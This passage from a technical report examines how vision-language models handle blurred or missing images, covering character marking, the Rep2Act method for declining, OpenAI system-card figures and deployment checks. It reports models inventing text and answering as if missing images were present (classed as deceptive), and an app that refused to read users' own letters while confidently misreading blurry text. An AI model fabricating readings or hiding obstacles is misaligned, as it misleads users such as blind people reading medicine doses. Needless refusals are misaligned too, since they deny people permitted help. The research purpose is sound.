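Guan's definition suits a search index or an ordinary transcription, where "Tot□l" would only be a nuisance. It also covers misreadings of sharp text, which He's marks exclude by design. As Lee and colleagues point out, He's labels measure whether a model detects that the visual evidence is missing.

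That makes He's definition better where the state of the document matters, as it does to a historian or a lawyer. His definition also treats the two phone digits alike, while Guan's reward counts a tag on the lucky guess as a false alarm. Over many examples, this difference does little harm with digits, because nine guesses in ten will be wrong. It matters more for a common surname that the model gets right half the time, because the error rate would fall below the threshold for a tag.

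Guan's approach needs less annotation because it uses only the correct text, while He's needs the position and visibility of every character. That probably helps explain why KIE-HVQA has 2,000 training items while Blur-OCR has 107,520. But He's answer key stays valid for any model, whereas Guan's tagged examples contain one particular model's mistakes, so a developer with a better model would need to make new examples.

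A transcription could combine the two, using □ where nothing is legible and tags where the model has guessed, so each reader could decide how much inference to accept.

### From artificial damage to real documents

In both tests, software created the damage, in much the same way as in the training images. The scores therefore show that a model can learn to mark artificial damage, but this ability is mostly untested on real damage such as coffee stains, folds and faded microfilm.

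A blurred patch in an edited image often has an unnatural edge, where the paper's texture suddenly turns smooth. A model could learn to detect that edge, score well on new images made with the same software, and miss a real smudge without one. In KIE-HVQA, the damage also falls on the characters of the answer, while real damp spreads across lines regardless of which characters a question is about. He's training data did include some real scanning noise, from a collection of scanned forms called FUNSD.

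What a model learns from this text may not transfer to other documents either. Project Gutenberg's books are old and widely copied, and models have probably seen many of them in training. A model might complete a blurred sentence from memory and correctly learn that it needs no tag. The same confidence would be misplaced on a receipt or a police file, because the model has not memorized the total or the suspect's name.

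Related work gives mixed evidence on whether results carry over to new kinds of data. Yao and colleagues concluded from tests on altered images that their probes had learned general signs of uncertainty, not patterns specific to one dataset. But when Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to reduce errors in Greek and Arabic editions by intervening while the models ran, without retraining them, the interventions often had opposite effects in the two languages. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) presents a small network that checks images for blur before a larger model reads them. Its results all come from one collection of motion-blurred pictures, and the paper lists poor focus, low-light noise, compression and scanner skew as untested.

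A developer can test fairly easily whether marking carries over to damage unlike that in the training data. One way is to leave one type of damage, such as covered patches, out of training and then test on it. A better way is to collect a few hundred real documents that each have a good and a poor copy, such as a receipt photographed before and after it got wet, or an archive page with both a good scan and a poor microfilm. The good copy supplies the correct text, so the developer can compare precision and recall on the poor copy with the scores on artificial damage. If recall drops from 0.62 to 0.3, most errors will reach the reader unmarked, and readers who have learned to trust the marks may check less carefully than they would without them.

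## Training a model to decline a question the image cannot answer

Marking doubtful characters works for transcriptions, where most of the text is legible. But when someone asks for one detail, such as the number on a distant sign, it may be completely illegible, and then the model has to decline the question.

### Learning from example refusals

The simplest way to teach a model to decline is supervised training. A developer collects questions that can't be answered from their images, pairs each with a reply such as "I cannot answer", mixes these pairs with ordinary questions and answers, and trains the model to imitate the replies.

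This procedure doesn't make the model check the image. Training favours a refusal on these items whatever cue the model uses to recognise them, including telltale wording like the wording He and Chen found in MM-UPD. A model trained on such questions could refuse oddly worded questions even when the image is sharp, and still answer a blurred image's questions if they are plainly worded.

Mixing data from different sources can cause the same problem. He and Chen's own training set includes 1,703 answerable questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, and 1,703 unanswerable ones from VizWiz. A model could separate the two groups just by recognising snapshots taken on a phone. To avoid this, the researchers used these examples only to teach the model how to word its replies. It learned when to decline from 1,226 VAD-R questions, whose wording gives little indication of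 whether they can be answered.

Even with cleaner data, training on example refusals had mixed results. The researchers He and Chen trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four styles of reply and tested it on 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. For an answerable question, any attempt to answer counts as a right decision, even if the answer is wrong. The last row shows their own method, Rep2Act.

| Training replies | Answerable: attempted | Unanswerable: declined | Right decisions |
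|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 100% | 13% | 57% |
| Short | 98% | 28% | 63% |
| Short, after written reasoning | 81% | 73% | 77% |
| Detailed, with the reason for declining | 92% | 63% | 78% |
| Detailed, after written reasoning | 88% | 65% | 77% |
| Rep2Act | 87% | 86% | 86% |

Short refusals changed little. Adding reasoning made the model decline far more often, including on 19% of the questions it should have attempted. With each of the three better formats, the model made almost the same number of right decisions (230 to 233 out of 300), but the balance between answering and declining differed. The choice among them therefore seems to affect how readily the model declines more than how well it distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

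### Putting the decision first

The model's hidden states already separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well before any of this training. To strengthen that signal, He and Chen first trained the model to move its hidden "answerability" score for a plain question toward the score it had when asked, yes or no, whether the question could be answered. Correct decisions rose from 76.67% to 77.33%, a gain of two questions out of 300. Changing the hidden score affects the written reply only indirectly.

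Rep2Act, which they published in September 2026, works on the reply itself. The model writes a single decision token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, followed by a reason and then the reply to the user:

P(decision, reason, reply) = P(decision) × P(reason | decision) × P(reply | decision, reason)

Every term also depends on the image and the question. Putting the decision first gives training one specific token to correct. It also means the reason can't have influenced the decision, so a convincing reason doesn't prove the decision was sound.

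The decision to answer or decline combines two probabilities. One comes from the later layers of the network, where answerable and unanswerable questions were easiest to separate (layers 25 to 35 in the 3B model and 20 to 28 in the 7B model). The method takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt from each of these layers, scales each to length 1 and averages them. A small classifier turns the average into P_hidden, the probability that the question is answerable.

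The other comes from the model's ordinary output. At the decision step, every token in the vocabulary has a raw score, called a logit. The method compares just two of them, v_A and v_U:

P_token(A) = exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_U))

It then blends the two probabilities:

P(A) = α × P_hidden(A) + (1 − α) × P_token(A)

If the result is at least 0.5, the software inserts A; otherwise, it inserts U. The model then continues from there. He and Chen used separate questions to choose α, settling on 0.5 for the 3B model and 0.15 for the 7B model. Suppose P_hidden(A) is 0.30 and P_token(A) is 0.60. The 3B setting gives 0.45, so the model declines, while the 7B setting gives 0.555, so it answers.

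### The margin and route-contrastive losses

A loss is a penalty that training is designed to reduce. Rep2Act keeps the usual loss for imitating the example replies and adds three more, one for the small classifier and two for the decision and what follows it.

The margin loss makes the decision clearer:

margin loss = max(0, γ − s × (v_A − v_U))

Here s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and γ is the target gap between the logits, set to 1. If the question is unanswerable and the logits are 2.0 for A and 2.4 for U, the right token already has the higher logit, but only by 0.4, so the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero when the gap is 1, where P_token gives the right decision a probability of about 73%.

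The route-contrastive loss is meant to stop the model from writing U and then answering anyway, which would make a correct decision useless. Training computes N, the average negative log probability per token of the correct reason and reply, once after the right decision token and once after the wrong one, with everything else unchanged. A lower N means the model is more likely to produce that text.

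g = ½ × [N_reason(wrong) − N_reason(right)] + ½ × [N_reply(wrong) − N_reply(right)]

route-contrastive loss = max(0, δ − g)

The target δ is 0.1. If swapping the token raises N from 0.90 to 0.96 for the reason and from 0.50 to 0.58 for the reply, the average increase g is 0.07, and the loss is the 0.03 by which g falls short of δ. If g were zero, the text would on average be as likely after the wrong decision as after the right one.

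The total loss is the sum of the imitation loss, the classifier loss, the route-contrastive loss and 0.2 times the margin loss. Training first updates only the classifier, then updates it together with LoRA adapters, which are small added weights, while the model's original weights stay fixed.

He and Chen tested the 3B model with and without the two losses:

| Losses used | Right decisions | Replies that followed the decision token |
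|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.00% | 95.67% |
| Margin only | 78.33% | 89.00% |
| Route-contrastive only | 78.00% | 99.67% |
| Both | 86.33% | 99.33% |

Together the losses added 13 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. With the margin loss alone, about one in nine replies contradicted its decision token. Adding the route-contrastive loss nearly eliminated this.

In a series of runs with a weak route-contrastive loss, raising the margin weight from 0.2 to 2 made the model decline fewer unanswerable questions (61%, down from 83%). These runs appear to use the same 300 test questions as the main result of 86.33%, and the final system uses the weights that did best, so that figure may be slightly too high.

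The hidden layers contributed less than the method's design suggests. For the 7B model, the decision token alone was as accurate as the blend (88.33%), and for the 3B model the blend got three more questions right out of 300. A simpler version of the 3B model, trained only to imitate the decision token and the reply, decided correctly on 76.67% of questions, compared with 73.00% for the version in the first row of the table, which includes the classifier. Most of the benefit seems to come from the two losses on the output.

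### What the training gained and cost

On VAD-R, Rep2Act raised the share of correct decisions about whether to answer or decline from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3B model and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the 7B model. The 3B model declined 129 of the 150 unanswerable questions, up from 20, but it also began declining 20 of the 150 answerable ones. The 7B model declined about 134 unanswerable questions and 18 answerable ones.

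Training made the models wrongly decline answerable questions more often when the questions were about text and symbols, though this category has only 21 answerable and 21 unanswerable questions. After training, the 3B model declined 20 of the unanswerable ones, up from 4, and the 7B model declined 19, up from 2. But both also declined 5 of the answerable ones, all of which they had attempted before training.

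Much of the 7B model's improvement was possible without training. When He and Chen asked the original model whether each question could be answered, it correctly identified 90% of the unanswerable questions and 77% of the answerable ones. After training, it declined 89% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 88% of the answerable ones. So the training mainly reduced unnecessary refusals and removed the need to ask a separate question. The 3B model improved on both measures.

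A classifier can also decide whether to decline, without any change to the model. LVLM-LP, an earlier method, fits a simple classifier to the logits of the first token that the model would write. On the 7B model it was right 87.33% of the time, one point behind Rep2Act. But when it declines, it starts the reply with a fixed apology ending in "because" and leaves the original model to supply the reason. With LVLM-LP, only 26% of the 3B model's replies contained a correct answer or a correct reason for declining, compared with 30% without it. When the question was about the out-of-focus billboard described earlier, LVLM-LP's reply was that there was no billboard, while Rep2Act's gave the correct reason for declining.

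Rep2Act barely affected scores on three standard tests. The 3B model fell from 79.56% to 79.25% on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and neither model dropped more than 0.64 points on any of the three. Yet the 3B model declined 13% of the answerable questions in VAD-R. One likely reason is that VAD-R deliberately keeps answerable questions that might sound unanswerable. The 3B model also ran with α set to 0 on the standard tests, unlike on VAD-R, so the two sets of results don't come from exactly the same system.

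### Weak transfer to other tests

He and Chen also tested the trained 3B model on TUBench, which was not used in its training. With TUBench's own prompts, the model's average F1 for spotting unanswerable questions rose from 29.6% before training to 53.3% after. That was higher than GPT-4 Turbo (37.1%) and GPT-4o (52.2%) but slightly lower than GPT-4o mini (53.5%), and all three GPT models are old.

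F1 is a poor guide here because a model can raise its score by declining more questions. About half of TUBench is unanswerable, so a program that declined every question would have 100% recall and about 49% precision. Its average F1 would be roughly 65%, higher than that of every model He and Chen list. Accuracy can't be raised that way. Rep2Act's accuracy went from 59.2% to 64.9%, slightly below GPT-4o's 66.7%.

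The gains came from questions about code, geometry and tables. On general visual questions, the part most like VAD-R, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. After training on one kind of unanswerable question, Rep2Act was still not far above chance on other kinds. With a plain question and no special prompt, it made the right decision on 56.8% of TUBench and 55.4% of UNK-VQA, compared with 53.3% and 50.6% for the untrained model.

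### OpenAI's training on missing inputs

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model. Some coding tasks lacked network access, some tools returned errors, and some requests lacked something essential, such as the image the user was asking about.

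OpenAI tested the result by removing every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. It classified 87% of the replies from o3, an earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

This is strong evidence that rewards can change the behaviour, but the test closely resembles the training, since both delete the image from a request. The improvement may not extend to other requests. In the MIRAGE study, models including GPT-5 often answered as if a missing image were there, although it used different questions and judged the replies differently. OpenAI's results also don't include how often GPT-5 declined the same questions with the charts attached, so they don't show whether the training made it too cautious.

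Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results on the same test for GPT-5.2. This time OpenAI counted how often the model attempted an answer, and gave separate figures for prompts with strict rules about answer format, such as "Only output an integer", and prompts with lenient ones.

| Model | What OpenAI counted | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|---|
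| o3 | deceptive replies | 87% (formats combined) | – |
| GPT-5 | deceptive replies | 9% (formats combined) | – |
| GPT-5.1 | attempted answers | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | attempted answers | 88.8% | 54% |

The step from 9% to 34% may not reflect any change in behaviour, because the measure changed. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 can be compared, and GPT-5.2 did much worse. OpenAI attributes this partly to GPT-5.2 following the format when doing so conflicted with declining to answer.

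The figures only partly support that explanation. Demanding a fixed format brought the behaviour back in GPT-5.2 but made no difference to GPT-5.1, so a strict format does not always make a model guess. Even when the format was lenient, GPT-5.2's rate of attempted answers was 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's. Something else must also have changed, and GPT-5.2 may have a stronger general tendency to give users what they ask for.

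Broader measures of honesty did not show this problem. In OpenAI's sample of real ChatGPT traffic, the share of deceptive replies fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. Missing images are presumably rare in everyday use, so the overall rate of deceptive replies can fall even if a model gets worse at reporting that an image is missing.

OpenAI's later reports emphasise other tests. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimate rates of deception in representative ChatGPT conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two tests of whether the model deceives users, one on coding and one on an unavailable search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed to admit that the search tool was unavailable one-tenth as often as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging about admitting obstacles in general, but it isn't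 evidence about images. The card's vision tests cover only requests for disallowed content.

The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seems, judging by its title, to test whether the model admits that something prevented it from finishing a task. The title doesn't show whether the test includes missing images, so the GPT-5.2 figures appear to be the latest comparable ones. Those figures are a year old, and because they cover only OpenAI's models, they don't show how Anthropic's or Google's models behave.

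### From a missing image to an unreadable one

A model that reports a missing image may still invent the text in a blurred one. GPT-5.2 left 46% of questions about missing charts unanswered when the format was lenient, but in SciFigBench it flagged a problem with only 8% of blurred labels that nobody could infer. The two tests use different charts, prompts and scoring, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It is also unclear how much of GPT-5's training carried over to GPT-5.2, because OpenAI describes its overall safety approach as largely the same but does not specify whether it repeated the training on missing images.

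A missing image is probably easier for a model to detect than a blurred chart label. The prompt then contains no visual tokens at all, which the model can detect without interpreting the question. To handle a blurred label, it has to find the right part of the image, determine whether the pixels there are good enough, and check whether the rest of the chart gives the answer, while its language prior supplies a plausible word.

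Missing images are also easier to train on. A developer can make an example by deleting the image from any question that depends on it, and the right reply is nearly always the same. For a blurred example, someone has to check that the label is unreadable and can't be worked out from the rest of the chart. A laboratory could easily end up with far more examples of missing images, and GPT-5.2's results would then partly reflect this imbalance in its training data.

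However, models don't always handle a missing image better than a degraded one. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B usually chose "unknown" for very noisy images but never when there was no image. In VAD-R, GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from the same company as GPT-5.2, was right about nearly all of the 42 text questions when asked whether they could be answered. When simply asked the questions, it declined fewer than a third of the unanswerable ones. The sample is small, and the whole sign or object in those photographs was often hard to see, which may be easier to notice than one smudged label on a sharp chart. But the result suggests that much of the problem is getting a model to decline when it can tell that text is unreadable, which Rep2Act tries to train, rather than getting it to notice.

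An experiment could separate these explanations. It would need an open model and a few hundred charts, each with a question about one label that the rest of the chart doesn't reveal. The tester would prepare several versions of every chart:

| Version | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | answer |
| A different label blurred | answer |
| The label in question blurred | decline |
| The label in question erased | decline |
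| The whole image black | decline |
| No image | decline |

Before any training, the tester asks the plain question about each version and also asks, yes or no, whether the image allows an answer. If the model correctly says no when the image is missing but yes when the label is blurred, it finds the blur harder to notice. If it says no about equally well in both cases, but admits only the missing image when asked the plain question, it can notice the blur but doesn't report it in its answer.

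The tester then trains three copies of the model on the same answerable questions. The first copy also gets questions with the image missing, the second gets the same number of questions about blurred labels, and the third gets no unanswerable questions. The tester runs the full test on all three copies using new charts, with and without an instruction to reply only with the label.

If the copy trained on missing images also starts to admit when a label is too blurred to read, the habit of admitting a problem transfers, and OpenAI's kind of training could help with poor scans. If only the copy trained on blurred labels does so, the obstacle is mainly a lack of suitable examples. If neither copy improves on blurred labels, the model may be unable to detect the blur well enough, and more refusal training is unlikely to help. Testing 200 charts per version would be enough to detect a difference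 between 10% and 20%.

The charts with a different label blurred show whether the copy trained on blurred labels has merely learned to refuse damaged images.

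## Using these models on poor images

Most organisations that use a vision-language model on receipts, letters or product photographs can't retrain it. They can still decide which images reach the model, what form its answers may take, how strong a warning must be before they withhold an answer, and what to do next.

### Checking the image first

A separate program can check an image's quality before it reaches the model, so the check does not depend on the model's own confidence signals. Ferdous recommends such a check for very dark photographs, where both confidence signals failed. *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography* describes ImageQX, a program of only 15 megabytes that checks skin photographs before they go to a dermatologist. It gives a reason when it marks a photograph as poor. Its developers calculate that it would have stopped 1,819 unusable images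 while they were collecting their data.

A general vision-language model may be a poor judge of image quality. *Q-Doc* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could grade 4,260 phone photographs of documents on a five-step scale from "excellent" to "bad". The grades from the best model, DeepSeek-VL2, had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the reference grades, where 0 means no relationship. GPT-4o's was 0.13. Newer models may do better, but an operator should test one before relying on it.

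How strict the check should be depends on how accurately the model describes flawed pictures. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, using 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind people for VizWiz. The set includes only products the researchers could identify themselves. A caption had to give the right product, brand and variety, so "Lemonhead candy" was wrong for a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends. Four researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand.

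| Problem with the photograph | Images | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Product partly out of frame only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
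| All flawed images | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

Small differences between photographs could matter a great deal. All four models failed on a blurred, rotated box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was out of frame. In a second photograph, just as blurred and rotated but with the whole "M" in view, three of them got it right.

Rejecting every flawed photograph would have prevented GPT-4.1's 284 wrong captions, but also 846 correct ones. It is better to reject only hopeless images at this stage, such as those that are almost black, and leave the rest to later checks. A score for the whole image would also miss one smeared digit on a sharp receipt.

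### Allowing "unreadable" field by field

If a form demands a number in every field, the model can't say that one is illegible. GPT-5.2, for example, attempted far more questions about missing charts when the prompt demanded a fixed format. A safer form asks for a status beside each value and lets the value be empty:

| Field | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2026-11-04 | read |
| Total | 12.50 | inferred from the items |
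| Phone number | none | unreadable |

The user can then keep the good fields when one is bad. Garg and colleagues found that many captions they had marked wrong were partly right, and they propose that systems withhold only the doubtful parts. They did not test this, and they warn that a model may ignore an instruction to abstain. The status column therefore needs testing like any other model output. A warning signal, such as the lowest token probability in each field, can supplement it.

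### How many flags are false

Suppose a system processes 1,000 images, 50 of them unreadable, and its check catches 94.9% of the unreadable images and passes 68.4% of the readable ones. Both percentages are averages for the three closed models that He and Chen asked whether a question was answerable. The second column shows the same check when half the images are unreadable.

| Result | 50 unreadable | 500 unreadable |
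|---|---|---|
| Unreadable images flagged | 47 | 475 |
| Unreadable images missed | 3 | 25 |
| Readable images flagged | 300 | 158 |
| Readable images passed | 650 | 342 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 75% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but in the first, six flags in seven are false.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how harmful an invented value is compared with an unnecessary review. Suppose a person reviews every flagged image and catches every unreadable one, and the model invents a value for every unreadable image that gets through. With 50 unreadable images, it takes about seven reviews to catch one invention, so the check is worthwhile if catching one is worth more than seven reviews. Reviewing the unflagged images as well would catch only two or three more, at roughly 250 reviews each. With 500 unreadable images, catching one invention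 takes about 1.3 reviews among the flagged images and 14 among the unflagged ones.

The same comparison helps to set the threshold. GPT-5.4 mini, the least cautious of the three models, caught 89.4% of the unanswerable questions and accepted 90.1% of the answerable ones. Moving from its rates to the average would catch about three more of the 50 unreadable images and add about 209 reviews, or 76 reviews per extra catch. With 500 unreadable images, each extra catch would take only about five reviews. A stricter threshold is worthwhile only if missing an error is worse than doing the extra reviews. This applies the penalty rule for wrong answers to checking. Doing 76 reviews may be worthwhile to catch a wrong medicine dose, but not to catch a wrong shop name on an expenses claim.

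The share of unreadable images varies widely. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), two annotators found 83 of 1,475 recaptured document pages (5.6%) unreadable. *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, a review of skin photography, reports that about 5% to 20% of photographs taken by trained clinicians were of low quality, compared with 10% to 40% of those taken by patients, though a low-quality photograph is not always unreadable. Operators can estimate the share among their own images by labelling a few hundred recent ones.

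### What to do after a flag

The easiest response is for software to crop the doubtful field from the original file and send it to the model again at full size. This can clear many false alarms without human review, but only if the original contains the detail. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* shows long pages where fitting everything into one recaptured image destroyed the fine print, including emergency contacts and a high-voltage warning. Enlarging that part of the image would not recover the text. The system should skip this step if a crop would give the model no more pixels per character than it already had.

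Garg and colleagues suggest using image-generation tools to fill in the missing part of a badly framed picture. That could save the user from taking another photograph, but the generated part would be a guess, so it should not count as evidence of what a label says.

If the object is still available, a new photograph can capture what the first one missed. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* describes software that checked the quality of 5,176 eye photographs during screening. It flagged 1,487 as poor, and staff immediately retook them. Of the new photographs, 71.6% were good enough. With them, the system detected 87.6% of cases of mild disease, up from 78.5%.

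Asking for another photograph later works less well. *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma* reports that clinical staff requested further photographs 111 times and patients supplied them only 48 times. An app should therefore check the photograph of a receipt while the customer is still holding the receipt. For old microfilm, a new scan helps only if the film or the paper original is sharper than the existing scan.

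A second reader is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that when they altered characters on a page, every vision-language model's output differed more from the printed text than that of either traditional text-recognition program. A traditional program is therefore a good second reader for print, although it will also raise many false alarms on a bad scan. A second vision-language model may make the same wrong guess as the first. For example, Gemini, Llama and Molmo all identified a badly framed twelve-pack of Sprite Zero as Pepsi Zero.

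Agreement between models is still worth measuring. In *OCR-Quality* (2025), a method based on it scored an F1 of 48 at grading transcriptions, compared with 40 for GPT-4o alone. Disagreement is a reason to check a transcription again, but because neither score is high, agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

A human reviewer can find the paper original, phone the customer or recognise a name from another page. To limit guessing, reviewers should read the crop before they see the model's answer, and they should be allowed to mark it unreadable. They may stop looking carefully if most flags are false. If nobody can read the field or find a better source, it should stay blank.

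### When the user cannot check by eye

Blind people often can't check a model's answer against the picture. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI tools to describe images, most often the apps Be My AI and Seeing AI. More than half rarely or never had a sighted person verify product descriptions. Thirty-nine said they relied mostly or almost entirely on AI to read medicine labels.

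Several people in the survey described wrong answers that could have caused harm. One person's app identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband was severely allergic. Another app gave names of medicines that were not on the packet. People discovered such errors through experience or from a sighted person, so the survey probably understates how often they happen.

Refusals also frustrated some people. Be My AI can tell users that a photograph is unclear, and 26 of the 47 people who commented on this feature liked it. Others said they could not tell whether the problem was the light, the angle or the position of the object. One objected that "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Only six of the 86 people felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph had failed.

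*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. They asked 549 questions that their photographs could answer. The app gave false information in response to 22.2% of these questions and declined to answer 10.8%.

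The app had the most trouble with text. It gave false information in response to 54 of 156 requests to read text or graphics, including wrong cooking times and medicine doses, such as 100mg instead of 200mg. It declined 28 of the requests, mostly because it classed the content as sensitive, yet it answered confidently when text was unreadable. Its refusals therefore kept people from reading their own letters but didn't protect them from wrong answers about blurry text. Users still rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and one gradually stopped checking answers because earlier ones had been right.

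### Telling people how to retake a photograph

Useful advice tells the user which specific movement to make. Participants in the diary study wanted an app to tell them, for example, that a receipt was upside down and to turn it while keeping the phone still. Early models gave much vaguer advice. *VIAssist* (2024) found that GPT-4V's suggestions included checking that the text in the photograph was readable, which a blind person can't do.

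Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Right this way*, tested whether models could say which way to move the camera. GPT-4o chose the correct direction for only 19% of 291 badly framed VizWiz photographs. They then cropped other photographs on a known side and used them to train LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model. Its accuracy on the badly framed photographs rose from 1% to 43% in the version with the best overall score, and it confused opposite directions less often. A later system, *PhotoFramer* (2025), could still mix up left and right. Anyone planning to let a current model direct the camera should first test whether it makes this mistake.

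An app can instead measure where the object is. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a prototype that runs an object detector ten times a second and announces the object's position. When four blind or low-vision people used it to centre products, the average error was 46 pixels, compared with 123 for Seeing AI and 127 for an iPad's own camera. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, and a centred label can still be blurred. Several people in Garg's survey complained about Seeing AI's guiding beeps, one of them because the app tried to fit a whole object into view when only a small part mattered.

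Training the photographer also helps. In *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, Saade compared three sets of skin photographs from each of 360 patients. Remote diagnoses matched those made in person 79% of the time when patients took the photographs unaided, 84% when patients took them after brief training, and 87% when a doctor took them. But training does not always work. *Challenges in Teledermoscopy Diagnostic Outcome Studies* cites a study in which 36% of images were poor even though the doctors who took them had attended a one-hour course.

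Some people can't hold a camera steady even with good advice, which is one reason Garg and colleagues put improving the models first. Repeated attempts also take time. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that blind users' conversations with Be My AI ran to as many as 21 turns, and that repeated attempts to get a usable picture were one cause of long conversations. After one or two failed photographs, an app should offer to connect the user to a person.

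### Signs that the safeguards are failing

A warning that never appears may have stopped working. If 5% of images are unreadable and a check catches 94.9% of them, the chance of seeing no flags in 100 images is less than 1%. Some warnings never worked. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence, for example, hardly changed even when most of its answers were wrong, so a cut-off below its usual level would probably have caught very few of the wrong answers.

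It is also a bad sign if every date the model reads from a batch of poor images is valid and every phone number has the right number of digits. Format checks often won't catch invented values, because a model that invents a phone number usually gives it the right length. The operator can test for invention by mixing in pages with one field erased, choosing a field that can't be inferred from the rest of the page. Any value the model returns for that field is invented.

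Behaviour can also change when the provider updates the model, as it did between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on questions about missing charts. A fixed set of 50 unreadable fields, each paired with a legible copy, is enough to reveal a large change. If the model marked 45 of the unreadable fields as unreadable last month and marks only 35 now, the drop is unlikely to be chance. The legible copies show whether the model has started refusing to read legible text.

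The operator should rerun this set after any change to the model, prompt or image size, and also on a regular schedule, because some providers don't let customers lock the model version. Garg and colleagues could specify a dated version of GPT-4.1, but Google offered them nothing more specific than "gemini-2.5-flash".
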